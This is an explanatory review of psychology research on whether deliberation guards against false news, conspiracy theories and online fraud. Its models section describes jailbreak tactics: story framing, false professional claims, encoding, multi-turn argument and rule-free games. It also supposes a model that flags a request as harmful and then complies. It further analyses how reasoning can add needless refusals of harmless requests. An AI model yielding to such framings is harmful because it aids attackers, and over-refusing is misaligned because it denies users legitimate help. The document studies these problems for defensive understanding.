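# Does deliberation protect against manipulation? Human evidence and what it suggests about reasoning models

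## What counts as deliberation and how its effect is measured

Psychologists use "deliberation" to mean slow, effortful thinking that can revise a person's first response. Manipulation is getting someone to believe or do what they would reject if they saw the situation accurately. Researchers have often studied whether stopping to think makes people harder to fool with false news, scams and bad arguments, or whether it sometimes just gives them better excuses for being fooled. Many language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write out their reasoning before they answer, which raises the question of whether any protection people get from deliberation extends to these models.

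People's belief that deliberation protects against manipulation is weak evidence that it does, though it may, because they tend to favor deliberation even when it is no more accurate than intuition. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning*, De Neys and Raoelison (2025) described imaginary people who reached their conclusions by either quick intuition or long reflection, and asked participants how well each one reasoned. Participants preferred the reflective person even when both were described as equally accurate. In one study, they could win a pound by betting on which of four such people would solve a problem. About 77% bet on the accurate reflective person and 22% on the equally accurate intuitive one. The preference persisted under a tight deadline, so it seems to be intuitive itself.

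### Fast intuition and slow deliberation

Dual-process theory divides thinking into two types. Intuition, or "System 1", is fast and takes little effort. Deliberation, or "System 2", is slow and takes attention and motivation. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) illustrates the extremes with two examples. You recognise your maths teacher's face at once, whether you want to or not, but nothing comes to mind for the square root of 19,163 until you start calculating. The interesting problems lie in between, where intuition produces a wrong answer that a moment's checking would expose.

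Frederick built the three-item Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) out of such problems. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball together cost 110 cents, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost 110 cents and the pair 120. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 100, so 2x + 100 = 110 and x = 5. The arithmetic is easy once you see the need for it, and Frederick remarks that almost everyone who doesn't answer "10 cents" gets the right answer.

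He had several reasons to believe that the wrong answer comes to mind first. Respondents who got the item right had often crossed out a 10 next to their 5, but nobody had done the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents estimated that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents estimated 62%, presumably because they had thought of the wrong answer too. People also do far better when the numbers are awkward (a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more), because no tempting answer comes to mind and they have to compute. Among 3,428 respondents, most of them American undergraduates, a third got none of the three items right and 17% got all three.

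In the traditional version of the theory, people reason well by correcting their intuitions. They think of an intuitive answer, notice that something is wrong, and override it by deliberating. Applied to manipulation, the theory implies that a false headline or a scammer's email is like the bat-and-ball problem, and that people who stop to check will catch the deception.

Deliberation is harder to define than the two labels suggest. Forst, a psychologist at the University of Mannheim, reports the criticism that speed and effort don't define it adequately, because neither is consistently present. Someone can spend a minute on a question without thinking it through. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* proposes that deliberation has several functions: response control, response generation, justification and regulation. Justification is especially relevant to manipulation,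 because the effort that lets someone catch a wrong answer can also go into building a case for keeping it. This is why the definition at the top describes deliberation as thinking that "can" revise a first response. Whether it does so in a given case has to be measured.

### Correlations, restrictions and second answers

The easiest way to test whether deliberation helps is to give people the CRT and another task, such as judging headlines, and see whether high scorers do better. Such studies can be large and can cover behaviour outside the laboratory, but CRT scores also correlate with other measures. Frederick found correlations of 0.44 with scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and 0.43 with the Wonderlic, a short intelligence test used by employers. The correlation with a questionnaire on how much people enjoy thinking was only 0.22. A high scorer who spots a fake headline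 may have reflected on it, or may simply know more.

The CRT items are also arithmetic problems, so scores depend partly on numerical ability. *Cognitive Reflection Versus Calculation in Decision Making (2015)* separated resisting the tempting answer from being able to do the arithmetic, and attributed the link between scores and better decisions to the arithmetic. Response times give the reflection account some support, since correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem took longer than the intuitive error in *Slower is not always better*. But even if the CRT measured reflection perfectly, a correlation would only show how people who tend to reflect differ from others, not what happens when a given person thinks for longer about a given item.

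To measure the effect of deliberation, experimenters restrict it. They set a deadline, or they impose a memory load by having participants hold a pattern or a string of digits in mind while they answer. They assign the restriction at random, so differences in ability and knowledge should even out between the groups. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, gave about half of their 760 participants six seconds to judge each headline and let the rest take as long as they liked. The students in *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?* gave more of the tempting wrong answers to CRT-like problems under time pressure.

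Restriction experiments do show a cause, but it is hard to say what that cause was. A deadline limits reading and remembering as well as reasoning, and Sultan and colleagues warn against equating a lack of time with a lack of reasoning. Nobody knows, either, how severe a restriction must be to stop deliberation. De Neys and Raoelison used a six-second deadline in one study, then shortened it to five and a half seconds in the next and made the memory pattern harder, to reduce deliberation a little further. When a restriction changes little, it may mean either that deliberation was having little effect or that plenty of it still took place.

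Experiments that limit people's thinking show how much their ordinary amount of thinking helps, but not whether extra thinking would help further. This matters a lot for the comparison with models. De Neys and Raoelison made some of their participants wait twenty seconds before answering, but they point out that making people wait does not necessarily make them deliberate more. And many people go on defending "10 cents" even after they are shown the arithmetic that contradicts it.

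In the two-response design, each person answers the same question twice, first quickly and then with time to deliberate. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, showed participants a headline while they were memorising the positions of five dots in a four-by-four grid. Participants had seven seconds, the average reading time in a pre-test, to say whether the headline was accurate. They then saw it again and answered with no deadline and no dots to remember. The deadline depends on the task. Voudouri, Bago and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning and cognitive control, fast and slow*, allowed three quarters of a second for naming the ink colour of a printed word.

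The design shows the direction of change. An answer can go from wrong to right, stay right, stay wrong, or go from right to wrong, and a single average would hide these differences. Most people who end up right started out right, which the correction story alone would not predict. On logic problems, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Bago and De Neys found that participants were right straight away about 30% of the time and corrected a wrong first answer only about 10% of the time. Voudouri and colleagues found the same pattern in the much simpler colour-naming task. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* describes this as the usual result, with the great majority of analytical answers after rethinking already given at the first attempt.

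This makes the CRT correlations even more ambiguous. Voudouri and colleagues distinguish the "smart deliberator", who is good at fixing bad intuitions, from the "smart intuitor", whose first intuitions are good. Both score well on the CRT. If high scorers resist manipulation mainly because they are smart intuitors, then telling everyone else to slow down will protect them less than the correlation suggests.

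Comparing two answers from the same person removes differences between people, but the person gives the second answer having just committed to a first. Bago and colleagues therefore ran a separate group who answered once, with no constraints. On headlines that went against participants' politics, this group told true from false better than the two-response group did even in its final answers, apparently because the rushed first answer had acted as an anchor. A two-response study without such a comparison group may well understate the effect of deliberation. Bago and colleagues had also planned to exclude trials on which people misremembered the dots, but they kept them because people with higher CRT scores remembered the dots slightly better, so excluding those trials would have skewed the sample towards reflective people.

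### Telling true from false, and believing less

All three designs need a score, and counting only the falsehoods people believe is misleading. If people believe fewer fake headlines after a course on spotting them, they may have become better at telling true from false, or they may just have become suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates these two effects.

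Discrimination (d') and response bias (c) are calculated from the hit rate, which is the share of true headlines that the judge calls true, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of false headlines that the judge calls true. Both measures assume that each headline feels plausible to the judge to some degree, and that the judge calls every headline above a chosen cut-off true. True headlines are assumed to feel more plausible on average, though some false headlines feel more plausible than some true ones. d' is the distance between the average plausibility of true headlines and that of false headlines, and c is how far the cut-off is from the midpoint between those averages.

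d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1 and 16% becomes roughly −1. The formulas assume that both sets of feelings follow bell curves of equal width, a simplification that is usually tolerable.

Suppose Judge A calls 68% of the true headlines and 33% of the false ones true, while Judge B calls 50% of the true ones and 18% of the false ones true.

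- Judge A: d' = 0.468 − (−0.440) = 0.908, and c = −(0.468 − 0.440)/2 = −0.014.
- Judge B: d' = 0 − (−0.915) = 0.915, and c = −(0 − 0.915)/2 = 0.458.

A and B are equally good at telling true headlines from false ones, since both have a d' of about 0.91. B believes fewer of the false headlines (18%, compared with 33% for A) only because B is warier, and B therefore also rejects half of the true ones. Counting only the falsehoods each believes would make B look like a much better judge. Someone who had learned to tell the headlines apart better might still accept 68% of the true ones, as A does, but only 18% of the false ones, which would give a d' of 1.38.

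*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 American experiments and found that people correctly judged 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones, which makes the average participant roughly like Judge A. People with higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones and also more inclined to answer "false", so a study that tested them only on fake headlines could not separate the two advantages. The paper also cites an example of the training-course problem, in which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that an apparent gain in spotting misinformation came from people simply calling more headlines false.

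B's wariness is the better policy if believing a false headline does far more harm than doubting a true one. But its effect on accuracy depends on how common false headlines are. Experiments usually use equal numbers of true and false items, and with that mix A and B score almost the same, 67.5% and 66%. If nine headlines in ten were true, A would get 68% right and B only 53%.

### Models that reason before they answer

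A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next from everything written so far. A model that answers the bat-and-ball problem straight away has to get from the question to "5 cents" in very few steps. If it first writes out some working, its later predictions can use intermediate results such as "then the total would be 120 cents". This written working is the model's chain of thought. At first, users could get it just by asking a model to think step by step. A reasoning model is a language model whose developers have trained it to write such reasoning by default.

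The main training method is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, typically in mathematics or coding, and training makes the kinds of text that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write out reasoning for the model to copy. Unless developers add other cases, this training doesn't reward the model for noticing that a user is trying to manipulate it, so any protection against manipulation would have to be a by-product.

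Developers also use safety training to teach models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. The attacker may present the request as part of a story, claim to be a doctor, put the words into code, or argue over many turns. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of manipulative inputs that get the model to do what the attacker wants.

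In reasoning models, the counterpart of human deliberation is the reasoning text produced before the answer, though whether it deserves the name is a separate dispute. The three human designs also have rough counterparts. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model that answers directly is like comparing people with high and low CRT scores, because the two models usually differ in much besides reasoning. Changing one model's thinking budget, the amount of reasoning text it may or must produce, is like a restriction experiment. Experimenters can raise the budget as well as lower it, which is hard to do with people, although more text doesn't necessarily mean better thinking, just as a longer wait doesn't. They can also collect one answer before the model reasons and another afterwards. The model can produce the second answer without seeing the first, which removes the anchoring that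 Bago and colleagues had to control for.

A model can behave like Judge B too. Suppose a model refuses 80% of jailbreak attempts and 5% of harmless requests. With reasoning switched on, it refuses 90% of the attempts and 11% of the harmless requests. The attack success rate has halved, from 20% to 10%. But if refusing a jailbreak counts as a hit and refusing a harmless request counts as a false alarm, d' is about 2.5 both before and after. The model has become more likely to refuse either kind of request, but no better at telling them apart. Since most users ask for harmless things, the added safety could come with many needless refusals, and a developer could have achieved the same result without reasoning. Attack success rates should therefore be reported alongside refusal rates for harmless requests, preferably ones that look alarming, like a question about how to kill a frozen computer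 process.

### Being misled and being talked into it

Most of the psychology research measures belief by showing participants a statement and asking whether it is true. Sultan and colleagues excluded decisions about sharing news from their pooled analysis because people's willingness to share a story is not a clean measure of whether they believe it. In most jailbreaks, however, the attacker wants the model to do something, such as write harmful instructions, and doesn't care what the model would say about them if asked.

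Some jailbreaks work by getting the model to believe something false. A user might falsely claim to be a nurse checking a lethal dose, and if the model rejected the claim, it would presumably refuse. This is fairly close to the headline experiments. Other jailbreaks need no false belief about the request. The user proposes a game in which the rules don't apply, or argues that refusing would be the greater wrong. A model might correctly label such a request as harmful in its chain of thought and then comply. Its discrimination would be excellent if measured by its labels but poor if measured by its actions.

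People's judgments and actions can also differ, and a few studies measure their actions. Frederick mentions an experiment by Nagin and Pogarsky in which participants could earn 20 dollars by answering six trivia questions correctly. The answers were within reach, but participants were asked not to look. Those who had answered "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem were more likely to look. This is only a correlation, and nobody was trying to persuade them to look. But they almost certainly understood the request, so if reflection kept the others from looking, it did not do so by correcting a false belief about the rule.

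## Whether thinking longer helps people recognise false news

The most direct evidence that deliberation protects people from false news comes from the two-response experiments of Bago and colleagues. They recruited 1,635 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs; 623 judged politically neutral headlines in a preliminary experiment, and 1,012 judged political headlines in the main one. Each person in the main experiment saw 16 headlines that had appeared on social media, half of them true and half false, with equal numbers favouring Republicans and Democrats. People in the two-response group first answered within seven seconds while holding other information in memory, then answered again without either constraint.

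When people reconsidered their first answers, they believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The gap between true and false headlines widened by 0.36 on the regression's log-odds scale, so the odds of accepting a true headline, relative to the odds of accepting a false one, grew by a factor of about 1.4. For example, suppose someone at first accepts 60% of true headlines and 25% of false ones. If they still accept 60% of the true ones after reconsidering, a shift of 0.36 lowers the 25% to about 19%. This is a useful improvement, but the person would still believe most of the false headlines that fooled them at first.

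People were more likely to believe headlines that favoured their party, and deliberation did not detectably change this bias. The coefficient for the change in bias between first and second answers was 0.004 (95% interval −0.16 to 0.17). So people didn't use the extra time mainly to defend their politics, although psychologists disagree about whether they do so in other situations.

The group that answered only once, without limits, also told true headlines from false ones better than the two-response group did in its hurried first answers, by 0.34 for political headlines and 0.61 for neutral ones. It accepted more of the true headlines that went against its members' own party, so deliberation didn't only reduce belief.

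The anchoring effect of a hasty first answer also appeared on neutral headlines, where people who answered only once did better (by 0.23) than the two-response group did on its second answers. It did not appear on headlines that suited people's politics, and Bago and colleagues don't know why. If this holds outside the laboratory, someone who reacts to a post and then thinks it over will do slightly worse than someone who thinks before judging it. Bago and colleagues also point out that few of their participants believed much fake news before the study, so the sample may have missed the people most in need of protection.

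### Deadlines, phones and digits to remember

Sultan and colleagues used a deadline without a memory task, and paid participants five pence for each correct judgement. People with six seconds per headline got 69.6% right, and people with unlimited time got 72.7%, a difference of about one headline out of the 32 that each person saw. But the deadline was mild, since people in a pilot study took a median of 6.9 seconds when they had no time limit. Cutting about a second from the typical person's time lowered estimated discrimination between true and false headlines from 1.44 to 1.17.

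Response bias hardly changed. The deadline made people worse at recognising both true and false headlines, whereas in Bago and colleagues' experiment accuracy fell mainly for false ones. The two experiments differed in their headlines, payments and memory load, and any of these could explain the different results.

Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, tested 110 students at the University of Konstanz in their daily lives. For two weeks, the students received three notifications a day on their phones, each leading to a news item that an agency had just published. Some saw the original, some a paraphrase, and some a version into which an OpenAI model had inserted something false. About half the time, the item disappeared after seven seconds. With this time limit, students rated false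 items 0.22 points more accurate on a five-point scale, while their ratings of true items did not change reliably. The limit narrowed the gap between their ratings of true and false items by about a quarter.

Shevchenko and colleagues suggest that the students deliberated less under the time limit. But the limit applied only to reading, and students could take as long as they liked to decide. Without the limit, the item stayed on the screen next to the questions. Students under the limit lost the chance to reread the item while judging it, and unlimited time to think didn't make up for that.

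*Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues, 2026) found that a memory load on its own made no detectable difference to how well people recognised false headlines. In the experiment, 634 people, nearly all students at Chilean universities, judged 32 headlines about COVID-19. For half of the headlines, they had to keep a five-digit number in mind. The load clearly took effort, since people remembered 4.2 digits on average instead of 4.9. Yet they accepted 9.2% of false headlines with the load and 8.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Their ability to tell true headlines from false ones, measured by d', was about 2.8 in both conditions.

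The experiment may have missed a benefit of deliberation for two reasons. Participants had no deadline and took 0.7 seconds longer per headline under the load, which may have compensated for it. The headlines were also very easy for them. Their d' of 2.8 is more than twice that of the average American in the pooled headline experiments, and by late 2023 the students had had more than three years to learn whether masks work. Puebla and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, noting that making effort harder won't hurt people who can answer without it.

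### What high scorers do better

The largest body of evidence concerns which people are more likely to be fooled. The pooled analysis by Sultan and colleagues covers 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people in 31 experiments. People who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) were better at telling true news from false, with an estimate of 0.66, compared with 0.38 for age and 0.42 for being a Democrat rather than a Republican. They were also warier, with an estimate of −0.19, where a negative number means a leaning towards "false", the reverse of the sign convention for c.

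Education mattered much less. It had no credible effect on discrimination (0.07, with an interval that reached down to zero), so schooling doesn't seem to provide whatever the CRT measures. More educated people were also slightly more inclined to answer "true".

Sultan and colleagues also found that people leaned towards "true" when a headline suited their politics, and that this leaning was somewhat stronger among those with high CRT scores (an interaction of 0.16). They recommend caution because the effect is small and some studies with large, representative samples have failed to find it. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, didn't find it either. They tested 274 Americans on political headlines and 222 people, mostly British, on claims about COVID-19 vaccines. In both groups, CRT scores correlated with the ability to tell true claims from false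 ones (0.30 and 0.32), but not with how wary people were in general or how much they favoured claims that suited their own views.

A good part of the high scorers' advantage is present before they have had much time to deliberate, so deliberation is unlikely to explain all of it. In Bago and colleagues' experiment, people with high CRT scores were already better at telling true from false in their hurried first answers, though the advantage grew in their second answers. In the time-pressure experiment, Sultan and colleagues found no credible reduction in the advantage under the six-second deadline. Both results fit the idea of the "smart intuitor", whose first impressions are good.

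Numerical skill can't be the whole explanation. For the time-pressure experiment, Sultan and colleagues used a version of the test with little arithmetic. One item asks what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place, and the tempting answer is "first" although the correct one is "second". Four of the seven items in Hubeny and colleagues' test also required little arithmetic, and scores still predicted how well people told true news from false.

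Hubeny and colleagues found that the CRT overlaps with measures of self-reported willingness to consider evidence against one's opinions, liking for profound-sounding nonsense, and tendency to suspect conspiracies. A single underlying factor, which they call reflective open-mindedness, accounted for most of the relationship between these measures and the ability to tell true from false. A high CRT score may therefore indicate a general attitude towards evidence, which would affect what people read and remember long before an experimenter shows them a headline.

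Carefulness may also explain part of the correlation. People who click through a survey to collect the payment will fall for the trick questions and misjudge the headlines, which produces a correlation even if they reason about news in the same way as everyone else. Sultan and colleagues' pooled analysis gives some reason to worry about this. Workers on Mechanical Turk were much better at discriminating between true and false news than people recruited through Lucid (by 0.60), and Sultan and colleagues mention quick clicking as a possible cause. They also say it is unclear what exactly the CRT measures. High scorers might spend more time, resist a habit of believing what they read, or remember more useful facts, such as which sources are reliable.

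### Reflection and conspiracy theories

People who think more reflectively also tend to believe less in conspiracy theories, though this link is weaker. A meta-analysis of 145 samples found an average correlation of −0.189 between reflective thinking and conspiracy belief, with no sign that researchers had held back unfavourable results. The relationship is reliable but accounts for less than 4% of the variation in conspiracy belief between people. Tests such as the CRT and questionnaires about thinking habits gave almost identical correlations with general conspiracy belief (−0.175 and −0.173), so the link doesn't depend on using a test that rewards mental quickness.

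*Reflection Predicts and Leads To Decreased Conspiracy Belief* (2025) extended the finding to 48 cultures and reported a stronger association outside the rich Western countries where most earlier research took place.

These findings are weak evidence about discrimination, because conspiracy questionnaires consist almost entirely of far-fetched or false claims. Someone who disagrees with every item may be discerning or may just disagree a lot. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* (Imhoff and Bertlich, 2024) describes experiments that also included plausible conspiracies. In one, people with higher CRT scores were less likely to believe invented conspiracy theories that others had rated implausible, but their scores were unrelated to belief in the plausible ones. In another, the researchers gave participants several explanations for an event, one of them a conspiracy, followed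 by evidence for or against the conspiracy. People who described themselves as rational thinkers were less inclined to believe the conspiracy when the evidence was against it, but their thinking style made no difference when the evidence supported it.

This resembles the pattern Bago and colleagues found with headlines. Reflection seems to help people drop claims with visible flaws more than it helps them accept claims that are right. But the correlation can't show that thinking longer about a conspiracy theory weakens belief in it, and experiments that restricted or encouraged deliberation about such theories have found little or no effect.

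### Headlines that feel familiar

Some false impressions persist even when people think about them. People tend to believe statements they have come across before, even false ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Seeing a false political headline once can make people more likely to believe it later, according to research cited in *Beyond "fake news"* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021).

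In the pooled analysis, familiarity shifted people's answers towards "true" by 1.03 but had no credible effect on how well they told true news from false. Only six of the 31 experiments had asked about familiarity, but the shift was more than five times as large as the shift towards "false" from high CRT scores (−0.19). Sultan and colleagues also note that earlier studies found the familiarity effect in people of differing cognitive ability, and even in people who already knew the correct fact.

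These figures rest on people's own reports of having seen a headline, so they could partly reflect the opposite process, in which people think they have heard a claim before because it sounds right. Shevchenko and colleagues' data suggest this, because students who were unsure whether they had heard a story before gave false items an extra boost, even though the model had only just invented the false details. However, the invented stories may have seemed familiar because they resembled earlier news.

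In the time-pressure experiment, people who took their time did not discount familiarity. Familiarity raised the leaning towards "true" by 1.50 when people had unlimited time, and by 0.17 less under the deadline. If deliberation corrected the illusion, the deadline should have made it stronger. Hurried people may have had less opportunity to notice that a headline was familiar, or the hurry may have made everything harder to take in and so weakened the feeling of ease that comes with familiarity.

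It isn't always sensible to discount the feeling that a claim is familiar. True stories appear in many outlets, and a claim you have met several times from independent sources deserves some extra credence. But a manipulator can produce the same feeling by repeating a falsehood, and you can't tell from the feeling alone where it came from.

### Why prompts to think analytically often fail

An early attempt to get people to reflect looked promising. In *Analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories* (2014), Swami, Voracek and colleagues had some participants unscramble sentences containing words to do with reasoning, and gave others a questionnaire in a font that was hard to read. Both methods were meant to make people think analytically, and both apparently lowered belief in conspiracy theories.

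In *No evidence that priming analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories* (2024), Većkalov, Gligorić and Petrović repeated the two experiments with 302 and 488 participants, enough for a 95% chance of detecting the effects they were looking for. Neither method lowered conspiracy belief, but neither made people think more analytically either, so the replications don't show whether thinking more analytically would lower it.

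Research on religion had already cast doubt on similar prompts. In one experiment, 57 people looked at a picture of either Rodin's *The Thinker* or an ancient statue of a discus thrower, and those who saw *The Thinker* reported less belief in God. A much larger replication found no such effect. Saribay, Yilmaz and Körpe found that prompts changed how people described their thinking without improving their CRT scores, which probably explains why prompts can seem to work. Most people regard deliberation as the better way to think, so a participant who notices the hint may answer as they imagine a thoughtful person would.

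Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, compared sixteen techniques for encouraging reflection or intuition in an experiment with 3,667 people. Telling people to rely on reason did not increase reflection, nor did making them wait briefly or asking them to recall a time when careful reasoning had served them well. The most effective method was a longer training session on common errors of judgement. Isler and Yilmaz also recommend paying people for correct answers or asking them to justify their decisions. In an earlier experiment with 1,748 people, *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, training and justification also helped, but a delay did not.

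So "think longer" is poor advice if it only means waiting. People need a reason to use the time, or some idea of what to look for. Training gives them some idea of what to look for, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. People who have just learned how a tempting answer can mislead them will do better on a test made of tempting answers, even if they don't reflect more when reading the news.

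*Reflection Predicts and Leads To Decreased Conspiracy Belief* (2025) reports in its second study that training people on how thinking goes wrong lowered their belief in conspiracy theories, both in general and about COVID-19. This is better causal evidence than the priming studies provided. But the training could also have just made people warier of odd claims in general, and a drop in conspiracy belief can't rule that out.

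### What a second look has to work with

The bat-and-ball problem contains everything needed to solve it, so anyone who checks the sum can find the mistake, but a headline usually doesn't contain enough to show whether it is true. If a headline reports that a senator has been arrested, thinking longer about the sentence won't show whether that happened. A reader who can't look it up has to rely on what they already know and on any clues that come with the headline, such as its source or a detail that doesn't fit.

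Relevant knowledge therefore matters a great deal, though none of these experiments varied it directly. People in the pooled analysis discriminated better when the headline came with its source (by 0.44), presumably because many of them knew something about the source. In Shevchenko and colleagues' study, students who knew more about how the internet works gave false items lower ratings. Older people also discriminated better, and Sultan and colleagues suggest this may be because they have accumulated more knowledge. Mistaken beliefs should have the opposite effect. Ross and colleagues suggest that inaccurate prior beliefs may sometimes make reasoning ineffective. For example, a reader who is sure that the senator is corrupt can think carefully about the arrest and still find it entirely credible.

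Deliberation can also correct a judgement only if the first impression was wrong. The students in Puebla and colleagues' study mostly judged the COVID-19 headlines correctly whether or not they had digits to remember, and people with high CRT scores often do well on their first try. Thinking longer doesn't supply missing knowledge, so the people with the most to gain are those whose first impression is wrong but who know enough to discover this. They may be a fairly small group.

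Finally, the mistake has to be one that checking can expose. A slanted account of a real event may lack the implausible details that invented events often have. Ross and colleagues tested both kinds of story on 1,973 Americans. Among Democrats, higher CRT scores went with less belief in fabricated stories that favoured their own side (correlations of −0.36 and −0.21 in the two samples), but had no reliable relation to belief in slanted stories that did the same (−0.04 and −0.10). Republicans with high scores did believe fewer of the slanted stories that favoured their side, so reflective people can recognise slant too, but it seems harder to catch than fabrication.

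People who are able to check a story may not be motivated to. *Epistemic Rationality* argues that scepticism towards unfounded beliefs takes both cognitive ability and a motive to be rational, and most people scrolling through a feed have little at stake in whether a story is true. Those who do check can also rely on misleading cues. Sultan and colleagues cite studies in which even highly educated people, including professors, were swayed by objective-sounding language and official-looking websites. Examining such a site more closely may not help, because its creators chose what visitors would see. One remedy supported by evidence is lateral reading, which means leaving the page to see what other sources say about it.

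## Whether careful thinking protects people from scams

Believing a false headline usually doesn't harm the reader. A scam does harm, but only if the target complies with a request, such as one for a payment or a password. In principle, careful thinking could therefore help in two ways. The target may recognize that the story is false, or may believe it and still refuse the request. But scammers have a strong incentive to interfere with the target's thinking.

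*The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch, Wood and colleagues, 2026), a review of fraud research, describes how scammers deceived Charlotte Cowles, an American journalist who sometimes writes about money. A caller warned her of suspicious activity on her Amazon account and transferred her to a man who claimed to work for the Federal Trade Commission. He told her there were warrants for her arrest and transferred her to a supposed CIA officer, who promised to protect her savings if she acted quickly and told nobody. She withdrew $50,000 and handed it over for safekeeping.

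Headlines and scams can both frighten people, but a scammer can also pose as the police, set a deadline, forbid the victim to ask a friend, and answer objections as they come up. Scammers also keep changing their methods. Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025) report in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* that more than 260 new types of fraud appeared in China in the first ten months of 2020.

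Hanoch and colleagues describe psychological research on who falls for fraud and what prevents it as only just emerging. Most of the experiments relevant to deliberation leave out the money and most of the pressure of a real scam, and participants only have to tell fakes from real ones.

### Telling fake websites from real ones

*Analytical reasoning reduces internet fraud susceptibility* (Kelley, Hurley-Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies of how well people recognise fake versions of popular British websites. In the main studies, participants rated screenshots of a real and a fake version of each of six sites, including Amazon, PayPal and Lloyds Bank, from 1 (definitely real) to 7 (definitely fake). Their discrimination score was the average rating of the fake sites minus that of the real ones, so someone who suspected every site equally would score zero.

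In a sample of 299 adults matched to the British population in age, sex and ethnicity, the average score was 2.70. People who did better on the CRT tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.18, so the test accounted for about 3% of the differences in scores. What people said they knew about the internet correlated much more strongly with their scores, at 0.40. After Kelley and colleagues controlled for this knowledge, age and sex, CRT results explained a further 2% of the differences.

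To test cause and effect, the researchers gave about half of another 202 people a deadline of five, ten or fifteen seconds per site, depending on age. These deadlines were much shorter than the 20, 23 and 33 seconds that people in the same age groups had averaged in an earlier study. The deadline lowered the average score by about a quarter, from 2.54 to 1.89, and accounted for about 4% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.044). As in the headline experiments, it lowered scores about equally for people with high and low CRT scores, although this study was too small to rule out a modest difference.

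In another experiment, Kelley and colleagues tried to increase deliberation by telling 288 people to do the CRT either as quickly or as accurately as possible, and then showed them the websites. The accuracy instruction raised CRT scores by 0.31 of an item, and people with higher CRT scores were better at judging the websites. From these two results, the researchers calculated that the instruction had indirectly improved website judgements by 0.08 points.

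This effect is tiny, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Random assignment supports only the claim that the instruction affected CRT scores. The link between those scores and judging websites is the usual correlation, which would exist even if doing better on the three puzzles did nothing for how people judged websites afterwards. Kelley and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of how well the two groups judged the sites. So the deadline experiment is good evidence that cutting people's time makes them worse at this task, but there is little evidence here that encouraging them to think makes them better.

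### Experts and remembered warning signs

Among 288 people who worked in information technology, the correlation between CRT scores and discrimination fell to 0.10, which could be due to chance. Kelley and colleagues suggest that experts recognise fake sites by intuition, so being reflective adds little. This fits psychologists' findings about experts in other fields, but the data are mixed. The correlation was reliably weaker than the average of 0.23 across three studies of non-experts, but not reliably weaker than the 0.18 in the representative sample. In a second sample of 297 IT workers, CRT scores predicted discrimination about as well as they had among non-experts (0.30 points per correct item, compared with 0.32).

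In that second sample, the instruction to be accurate had no detectable effect. Experts scored 0.19 of an item higher on the CRT with the instruction and non-experts scored 0.31 higher, but the samples are too small to distinguish those two figures. It does seem clear that IT workers were better at the task, averaging 3.58 compared with 2.70 in the general population.

The last study suggests what the experts might have known. Kelley and colleagues showed 608 people 15 tips for spotting fake websites, such as checking the domain name for odd letters and being wary of pressure to hurry. Participants then took the CRT, wrote down as many tips as they could remember in a surprise test, and judged the websites. People remembered about a quarter of a tip more for each extra CRT question they answered correctly, and those who remembered more tips were better at spotting the fakes. Each remembered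 tip was associated with a score 0.16 points higher among people who had been told to be accurate when reading the tips, and 0.07 points higher among those told to be quick.

If this is right, part of the benefit of careful thinking comes before the scam arrives, because reflective people learn more about what to look for from the warnings they read. This would also explain why a short deadline doesn't remove their advantage, since a familiar warning sign takes little time to recognise.

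The researchers didn't control which tips people remembered, however, so those who remembered many may have differed in other ways. Kelley and colleagues adjusted for working memory and internet knowledge, but not for interest in the task. They also built the fake sites around published lists of warning signs and took the tips from similar lists, so participants who remembered the tips had something close to an answer key. Scammers can also read those lists. One tip was to look for the padlock beside the web address, but a fraudulent site can have one, because the padlock only shows that the connection is encrypted.

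Participants in this study scored 3.72 on average, slightly higher than the IT workers. Every participant saw the tips, so we can't tell how much of this was due to them. Still, the result suggests that a few minutes with the right information may matter more than the differences in reflectiveness that the CRT measures.

### Phishing emails and stolen cards

In phishing, a criminal poses as a bank, shop or other trusted organisation to get passwords or card details. Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, asked 224 students and staff at a British university to judge 36 emails, half of them phishing and half legitimate. Some participants had five minutes for the whole set, while the others worked at their own pace and took ten to fifteen minutes.

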